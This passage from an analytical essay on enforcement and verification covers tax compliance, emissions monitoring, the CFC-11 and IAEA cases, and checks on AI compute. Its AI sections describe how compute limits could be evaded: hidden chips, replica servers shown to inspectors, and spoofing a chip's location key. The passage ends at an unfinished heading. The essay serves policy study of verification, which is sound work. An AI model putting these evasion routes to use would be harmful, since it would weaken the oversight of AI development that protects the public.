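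These percentages measure money, not the number of people who cheat, and they include honest mistakes. Violations don't reach zero even for wages, but the misreporting rate is 55 times as high for an income source that the IRS can hardly see.

The misreporting rates come from returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS adjusts them upward with a statistical model because its auditors miss some of what people hide. In its projections for later years, it generally assumes that taxpayers still report their income as accurately as they did then. The overall compliance rate was 85.0 percent in both 2014–16 and 2022, but the IRS mostly assumed this stability rather than measuring it. The agency also lacks the data to cover corporations, illegal income and digital assets fully.

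Some of the gap has little to do with deterrence. About $94 billion of it is tax that people reported correctly but didn't pay on time. *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, estimates that deliberate fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or 2 to 6 percent of tax owed. The estimate includes evasion in the shadow economy, some of which the tax gap may leave out. Even the top of the range is less than half of the gap. GAO also considers it impossible to eliminate fraud.

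Recent staff cuts at the IRS could test the theory. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the agency had about 17,500 people in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Audit revenue fell by 35 percent in a year, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, while total tax revenue rose by 4.2 percent.

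Total revenue rose, but it could have done so even if the cuts did harm, because employers withhold tax from wages however many auditors the IRS employs. The Danish letters suggest that any damage will appear in self-reported income, probably slowly, as people notice that audits have become rarer. Measuring it would require new random audits. According to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026), the 2022 projection was still the most recent official figure in November 2026.

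### A meter in every chimney

The US Acid Rain Program comes closer to full monitoring than any tax system. It limits power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions by issuing tradable allowances, each covering one ton. At the end of the year, a plant must hold an allowance for every ton it emitted.

US law requires a continuous monitor, or a system that works equally well, at every generating unit. Plants report the results every quarter, according to a 2025 filing by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the EPA's *Standard requirements*, a plant with too few allowances must pay the penalty "without demand" and submit a plan to offset the excess. PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) puts the penalty at about $5,053 per excess ton for 2025.

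According to the EPA's *Progress Report*, 100 percent of the facilities held enough allowances in 2021, after exceptionally high compliance in earlier years.

A chimney monitor keeps running however clean the smoke is, and officials don't have to decide whether a violation is worth pursuing. The equipment and the penalty rule therefore commit the inspector to monitoring emissions and penalizing violations.

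Trading also removes the violators who are hardest to deter, those who would gain unusually large amounts by breaking the rule. A plant that would find it very expensive to clean its smoke can buy allowances instead, so it saves no more than their price by violating. If an allowance costs $200 and the penalty is $5,053, a 4 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a violation. With a working monitor the chance is close to 100 percent, so a far lower penalty would still deter violations.

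By 2021, however, the rule required very little of plants. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024) puts 2022 emissions at 852,000 tons, 93 percent below 1995. The programme's national cap, 8.95 million tons since 2010, is more than ten times that. Other pollution rules and the switch from coal to gas contributed to the fall. With allowances so plentiful, plants had almost no reason to cheat. The earlier years are better evidence for the design, because the cap still constrained plants then and compliance was already very high.

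The count also depends on the accuracy of the monitors. If a plant's monitor read too low, the EPA would record the plant as compliant unless somebody tested the monitor.

### Harrington's puzzle

Many other polluters face only occasional visits and small fines, and theory predicts that they will break the rules constantly. *Regulatory dealing*, by Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman, reports that the EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes, and that even a firm it does pursue can expect a penalty well below the cost of complying. Yet firms comply a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

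In Harrington's model, the regulator treats firms according to their records, much as Greenberg's tax authority does. Suppose complying costs a firm 10 a year, the regulator inspects each firm with a probability of 20 percent, and the maximum fine is 40. The expected fine is at most 8, so a firm that considers one year at a time always violates.

The regulator can also keep a watch list. An unlisted firm caught in a violation pays nothing but goes on the list. A listed firm pays 40 if caught in a violation and comes off the list if found complying. If firms value each year 5 percent less than the one before, being off the list is worth about 23 more to a firm than being on it. For a listed firm, complying avoids an expected fine of 8 and brings a one-in-five chance of leaving the list, which is worth about 4.4. These benefits total about 12.4, more than the compliance cost of 10, so listed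 firms comply.

In the long run, half of the firms are on the list and comply, although the regulator ignores every violation it finds and never collects a fine. The other half violate every year, so the model can explain why compliance is higher than the lack of fines would suggest, but it can't explain full compliance.

Heyes and Rickman suggest that regulators tolerate some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. For example, a firm might have two plants, where complying costs 10 at each and a violation at either brings an expected penalty of 6. If the regulator treats each plant separately, the firm violates at both. But the regulator can offer to overlook violations at one plant if the firm complies at the other, and threaten to pursue both if it doesn't. The firm accepts, because complying at one plant costs 10 while violating at both brings expected penalties of 12. Although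 the offer makes the regulator look weak, it gets one plant to comply instead of neither.

A fine may also deter firms other than the one fined. Shimshack and Ward (2002) find that fines for water pollution significantly reduced violations at the fined firm and at other firms under the same regulator. Milder enforcement actions had much less effect, and additional inspections had only a weak effect. If one fine changes the behaviour of 50 firms, dividing total fines by the number of violations greatly understates deterrence.

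The puzzle may also come from lumping different violations together. In Norway, inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations seemed rare. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) looks at minor and serious violations separately. Minor violations were widespread, and the authorities treated them leniently. Serious violations carried a credible threat of harsh punishment and were less common, roughly as Becker's theory predicts.

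This is the simplest of the four explanations, and the Danish tax data support the general idea, since there too the average detection probability combined two very different ones. Nyborg and Telle acknowledge that the explanation may apply only to Norway. The evidence that firms comply is also weakest where their compliance seems most surprising, because inspectors who come less than once a year can easily miss a violation that lasts a week.

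### The gas that should have disappeared

With a treaty, a government makes the promise, but companies in its territory have to carry it out. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned production of the chemical CFC-11 from 2010. Manufacturers had used it mainly to make insulating foam.

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could check the Montreal Protocol's ban on it without entering a factory. Foam made before the ban still leaks the gas, so emissions alone didn't prove a violation, and scientists had to track how fast its concentration fell. In 2018 researchers reported that the fall had slowed since 2013, which pointed to undeclared new production. Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021) puts emissions in 2014–16 at 25 percent above their 2002–12 average and calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

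Remote stations can measure the world's total CFC-11, but winds mix the gas too thoroughly before it reaches them for their readings to show where it came from. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to eastern China to detect individual plumes. They combined these readings with computer models of the winds to estimate how much of the gas came from that region.

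After the discovery, China announced new inspections and enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Park and colleagues estimate that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with 7,200 a year in 2008–12.

The timing suggests that exposing the excess CFC-11 emissions helped reduce them. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* reports that the excess began in 2012 and that emissions started to fall shortly after the problem became public in 2018. The violations therefore continued for about six years before they were exposed. The delay did limited damage, since Science News reported that the ozone hole was still on track to close within about 50 years.

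Smaller violations could have escaped notice. A hidden factory that caused 1,000 tonnes of emissions a year would have added about 2 percent to the global total, and 1,000 tonnes is also the margin of error in the 2019 estimate for eastern China alone. The researchers also couldn't identify where a large part of the illegal pollution came from. Science News attributes about half of it to eastern China, and Axios attributes about 60 percent of the rise to the same region. The treaty's members have since begun to extend the measurements to other regions.

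### Inspectors at the wrong sites

Nuclear inspectors also found out about violations late, for a different reason. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) lists six states that the IAEA had reported for breaking their safeguards agreements: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) dates the finding against Iran to September 2005. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again declared Iran in breach, citing failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations (Reuters, *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say*, 2025).

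The number of IAEA noncompliance cases depends on what qualifies. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight, including South Korea and Egypt, whose cases the agency settled with a single report each. According to the paper, most observers consider five of the eight serious.

Several states hid nuclear activities for many years. Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium through most of the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran concealed parts of its enrichment programme for about 18 years, until an exile group exposed a site in 2002. Libya hid nuclear work for roughly two decades and then renounced it. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian building that the agency later judged was very probably a reactor. Romania's new government reported an experiment from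 the Ceaușescu years. North Korea's was the only one of these cases in which the inspectors' own samples provided the decisive evidence, by contradicting what the government had declared.

Better measurements at declared plants would not have helped in most of these cases. Inspectors might have a 90 percent chance of detecting a theft from a declared store and almost no chance of detecting a plant they don't know about. A government that wants a bomb will choose the hidden plant, so the lower probability matters more. The agency could have met all its detection goals at the declared sites and still missed the programmes in Iraq and Libya.

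The discoveries in Iraq and North Korea led to reforms. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, inspectors had been unable to reach undeclared facilities, and in 1993 the agency drew up a programme to close this gap. The result was the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. States can decline to sign it, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so.

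Detection doesn't guarantee a penalty either. After the agency's staff report a problem, the governments on its board vote on whether to find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* argues that the board treated Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently. If inspectors catch 90 percent of violations but the board acts on half of those, a violator faces a 45 percent chance of a penalty.

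### What a high compliance rate shows

Roughly 180 states have safeguards agreements, and there have been only six or eight cases of noncompliance in more than three decades. But most of the 180 have never wanted a bomb and would comply without any inspectors, so the compliance rate must be much lower among states that seriously considered building one.

Scholars of international law have argued about such figures since the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) maintain that nobody can establish empirically how well states comply with their agreements in general. They treat "states usually comply" and "states violate treaties whenever it suits them" as competing assumptions rather than findings, and prefer to assume that states are inclined to comply. They attribute most violations to vague wording, governments' inability to carry out their promises, and the time that social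 and economic change takes. They argue that a treaty needs acceptable, rather than perfect, compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accept that compliance with treaties is high and that enforcement has played little part in it. Other researchers had concluded from this that treaties need better management more than they need penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disagree, because states choose what to sign and often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

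The deterrence condition shows how this choice can mislead. As on the railway, a penalty of 40 and a detection probability of 20 percent deter violations worth up to 10. If governments know this, they will sign treaties that require sacrifices of 5 and avoid those that require 50. They will then comply fully with every treaty in force, and an observer may conclude that a 20 percent detection probability is enough. A treaty that required a sacrifice of 50 would need a detection probability of 56 percent, and with only 20 percent everyone would break it.

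The argument has a weakness that Chayes and Chayes had in effect identified three years earlier. We can't show that a treaty required little without knowing how states would have behaved without it, which nobody can observe. Some cases are still fairly clear. By 2021 the Acid Rain Program's cap was so far above actual emissions that it can hardly have been restraining anyone. The ban on CFC-11, by contrast, required factories to give up a product that some still found profitable enough to make illegally.

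The CFC-11 case fits part of the managerial view, because the violations came from producers whom the Chinese government had failed to control. But outside measurements prompted inspections and enforcement inside China, and these appear to have ended the violations. Clearer treaty wording or more patience would probably not have shut the factories down.

Weak detection can produce a clean record, as can an undemanding rule. Suppose 20 of 100 states are cheating, and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of catching each of them in a given year. The chance that they catch nobody that year is 36 percent (0.95^20). The record would look the same if the threat of inspection had deterred every state, or if no state had wanted to cheat.

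Denmark's figures for income reported by third parties are convincing because neither an undemanding rule nor poor detection explains the low rate of evasion. Income tax takes a lot of money, and many people would rather not pay it. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half of the sample and still found almost no evasion on this income. No treaty has a record as good as this, partly because inspectors cannot search a random half of the world's states.

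## What can be checked about AI compute

An agreement to limit AI development needs something physical for inspectors to count, as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. Chips are better suited to this than trained AI models, which are files that their owners can copy. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their time, on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. Researchers use Nvidia's H100 as a unit for comparing chips. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need a building with heavy cooling equipment.

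Few companies can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) stresses that computing power mixes civilian and dangerous uses much more than fissile material does. The same rack of chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors have to find out what the chips have been used for as well as where they are.

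A party could break an agreement on compute by keeping chips it hasn't declared, by using declared chips for a forbidden training run, or by lying about what the chips did. How many chips a forbidden run needs depends on where the agreement sets the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, these runs would take:

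| Size of training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Under the highest limit, inspectors need to look only for enormous clusters, but under the lowest they also need to look for 1,000 chips in an ordinary commercial building. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a limit that is adequate today may have to be lowered later.

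Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early proposal for checking such rules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite it for tracking chips from the factory, re-running declared work, and protocols that prove what a training run did without revealing its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys these and many other checks, assuming that the violator is a major state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. It concludes that most of the methods need years of research before they can be used, though physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

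### Counting chips

The simplest check is a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set one up in less than a year. New chips would be fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but the millions of chips already in use would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them, partly because it looked only for large sites.

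An inspector with a registry can compare what should be at a site with what is there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip) by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Finding the gap of about 50,000 required both numbers, though the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

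The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has no such registry. Its records show what exporters shipped and to whom, but most buyers don't have to report what they still hold. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate shipping-document checks as the least effective way to locate chips, because documents can be false and a chip may pass through several resellers.

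They rate one untried method much higher. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who couldn't do so would face an investigation. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, a request for ten of the 136,000 would include a missing chip 99 percent of the time. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults. The method needs the registry, though, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

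### Visiting data centres

Physical inspection is the check most ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it can be deployed now, but that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and confirm that the machines work, but they can't tell what the chips computed last month or whether someone will move them next week. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits, as they do at nuclear plants.

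Visits can also fail to detect smuggling. US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China. An inspector who only counts servers will miss this, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment runs and checking the identity of the staff who present it. They consider video inspections cheaper but only moderately effective, because a remote inspector is easier to deceive.

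They propose inspecting in layers to limit the cost. An automatic check would run all the time, an anomaly would lead to a video inspection, and inspectors would travel only to the most suspicious or important sites. This could reduce the temptation to stop inspecting once everyone complies, because the automatic check costs little to run. But a violation would have to trigger that check before anyone looked more closely.

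### Sampling the records

To learn what the chips have been doing, inspectors could ask the owner to keep a record of all the work, then check some of the records at random. Suppose that 1 percent of the records are irregular. A single check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so 300 checks find at least one irregular record with about 95 percent probability. The total number of records hardly matters. With 30,000 records, 300 of them irregular, the checks would find only three on average, but one may be enough to expose the owner. The inspector has to draw the sample after the owner has handed over the records, for the same reason that the railway should draw its trains after the passengers have boarded.

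Three hundred checks do much less against a rarer violation. If 0.1 percent of the records are irregular, they find one only 26 percent of the time, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. Each check must also recognise an irregular record when it sees one. If it does so half the time, 300 checks of the original records succeed with 78 percent probability instead of 95. (False alarms add up as well. At 1 percent per check, an honest owner would face about three.)

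Random checks are less likely to find a forbidden run in a larger data centre, because legitimate work takes up a larger share of the chip-hours. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one hour of work by one H100. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so the run would take up 0.8 percent of them, and 300 random checks of single chip-hours would find it 91 percent of the time. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take up 0.08 percent, and 300 checks would find it only 21 percent of the time. The inspector would need about 3,800 checks to find it 95 percent of the time.

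Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version, in which the owner has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At the smaller site, the owner would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's work.

Checking a record properly means rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. This requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the owner's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." Inspectors could instead classify the work from outside, for example by its power consumption, but a determined violator could probably mislead them.

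Newer research tries to provide better evidence for these checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a way to record the traffic between a cluster and the outside world at the point where they connect, so neither side has to trust a processor inside the other's machines. The recording shows only what went in and out, so someone still has to establish that the declared work explains the traffic and that the agreement allows that work.

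Another option is to make some forbidden work impractical, which leaves less to verify. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that each group can send out text but can't exchange the much larger volumes of data that joint training requires. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would have to keep watching the cables, though, and progress in training over slow connections would make the limits less effective.

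### Chips that report their own location

The time a chip takes to reply to a message is also evidence of where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 500 km away. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method therefore needs servers near where the chips are supposed to be.

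Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software to verify chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, a tiny fraction of the chips' value. Engineers already have a basic version working on the H100. The method can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, and it doesn't reveal what a chip is computing or for whom.

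Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a product of this kind. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and on the two newest generations of chips it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

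Even if this method can catch a reseller, it may not catch a state. It depends on the chip's secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by the best-equipped governments, and in 2024 they expected secure replacements to take at least two years.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a more ambitious design, which is still a proposal. A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, would check or enforce the agreed rules, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Rival countries would each worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. One solution is for each side to supply its own processor and for the two to have to agree. The design could eventually report what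 a chip is used for as well as where it is.

Inspectors would also have to check that the factory had built these devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000. The chance of testing at least one compromised device would be 63 percent if 1,000 had been compromised, but 1 percent if only ten had. Secretly training a large model would take a great many compromised chips, so sampling gives reasonable protection against that. But they note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model that already exists.

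### Sites that nobody has declared

All of these checks start from a list of chips or sites. If a data centre isn't on the list, inspectors can sample every record at every declared site and still have no chance of finding it. Let *c* be the chance that a violation takes place at a declared site, *d* the chance of detecting it there, and *u* the chance of detecting it at an undeclared one. The overall detection probability is

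*cd* + (1 − *c*)*u*.

If *c* is 90 percent, *d* is 95 percent and *u* is 5 percent, the overall chance of detection is 86 percent. Perfect inspections at the declared sites would raise it only to 90.5 percent. Both figures are too high if violators can choose which chips to use. A party with hidden chips would use those for the forbidden run, which makes *c* zero and lowers the chance of detection to 5 percent. With the railway's penalty of 40, a 95 percent chance of detection deters gains of up to 760, while a 5 percent chance deters gains of up to about 2. Inspectors in Iraq had the same problem when they visited the declared nuclear sites and missed the secret ones.

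A chip registry would need extremely high coverage to rule out hidden runs. If it missed 1 percent of 20.2 million chips, each equivalent to an H100, the roughly 200,000 missing chips could together complete a run of 10^27 operations in under five months. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations on 1,000 hidden chips, the registry would have to cover 99.995 percent of all chips. These totals overstate the danger if the hidden chips are scattered among many owners, but not if one government has collected them.

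Satellites can find some undeclared sites. A data centre above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, usually has cooling towers or chillers that are too large for an ordinary building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses have similar demand.

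The 10 MW figure comes from a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Based on the figures in the table, remote sensing could help a lot with verifying a limit of 10^27 operations but very little with one of 10^24. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips from the factory, and search for secret buildings as a supplement.

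Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't detect, such as a false record at a declared site. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, and governments can offer rewards and protection without any new technology. A bill that the US Senate has passed would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have 60 days to start investigating a credible report.

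Whistleblower rewards of this kind suit a regime with few violations because the government pays only when there is something to report, whereas a railway has to pay its inspectors even when every passenger has a ticket. But a small site has few employees who could report it, and people who work for a secretive state risk much more than their jobs by reporting it.

### Chip smuggling as a test

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls are the closest thing to a real trial of compute verification, but they test only whether inspectors can keep chips out of a country. They don't limit what anyone else does with the chips.

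Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two approaches. One adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations (nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents), then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell.

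The main uncertainty is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 percent of diverted compute has been detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range starts at 10 percent and ends at either 60 or 80 percent (the report gives both). As with the fines in Castellón, one can't tell from the recorded cases how many others there were.

Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to about 1.5 million chips of a recent type or 2.1 million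 of an older one.

Nvidia has described smuggling as insignificant. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a spokesperson who put diversion in recent court cases at less than 0.5 percent. The total could be much higher, because court cases cover only detected smuggling. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, 0.5 percent in court cases would mean 2 percent overall, not far from Epoch AI's 3 percent.

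Prosecutors have brought several large cases. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* describes charges from March 2026 against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought $2.5 billion of servers over two years, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. Taiwan has charged nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. The courts have yet to rule on any of these accusations.

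The deterrence condition suggests why such cases may not be enough to deter smuggling. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million of chips gains up to $50–100 million. If the probability of detection is 25 percent, the penalty has to be at least three times the gain, or $150–300 million. A long prison sentence may be as bad for a smuggler as losing that much money. But many of those involved live outside the United States, and selling the chips isn't illegal in China, so smugglers are less likely to be punished than detected.

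Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers that sell to data centres and cloud companies. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted chips. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, but had stopped selling to it after some inspections were blocked. The Justice Department is also investigating.

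Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to two House committees the day before. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers found the two accounts contradictory and doubted the company's controls.

Nvidia has a conflict of interest as an inspector, because it earns money from each sale while others bear most of the harm if the chip is diverted. US law doesn't fully correct this. A company is generally liable when a reseller diverts its chips only if it knew about the diversion. It must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them, but a seller that asks few questions is still less likely to find a reason to refuse an order. BIS has no such conflict, but Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated.

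Congress is close to requiring more. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to show whether the chips have gone to a forbidden country. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version didn't require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The industry's trade association called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

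On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. It gave no timetable and specified no penalties for refusing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The measure isn't law yet, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

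The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that buyers could prepare for predictable visits. This is a serious problem if inspectors are looking for chips that shouldn't be there, since the owner can move them out in time. It matters less if they are looking for missing chips. A chip running in Shanghai will still be missing on the day of the audit, so a predictable count can reveal its absence if the inspectors can tell a working chip from a replica.

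A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any, and Epoch AI left such rentals out of its estimate because US rules generally allowed them. The Commerce Department restricted remote access from 19 November 2026. To enforce that rule, inspectors will have to rely largely on what cloud companies know about their customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate identity checks on customers as moderately effective and checks of their declared purposes as weak.

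## Whether monitoring can hold an AI pause together

Checks on compute can sustain an agreement only if a country that discovers a violation still has time to act. In a pause on frontier AI, the greatest danger is a breakout, a secret violation that gains a decisive advantage before others can respond. The response window is the time after a breakout begins during which the other side can still cancel that advantage.

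The United States and China have no AI pause in place. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the new arrangements include no verification or enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could allow more cooperation by making each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments.

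Some proposals go much further. Under Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how long such a pause could last if either country can refuse to join or secretly cheat.

### Two countries and four outcomes

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. During the pause, both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development as soon as the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Copying the leader's ideas initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, but less remains to copy as the gap closes.

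Each country can pause or advance. The leader's payoff comes first in each box:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what comes afterwards is worth 4. The countries expect equal shares of that control unless one of them breaks out and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

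- cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

### Enough to deter, and cheap enough to accept

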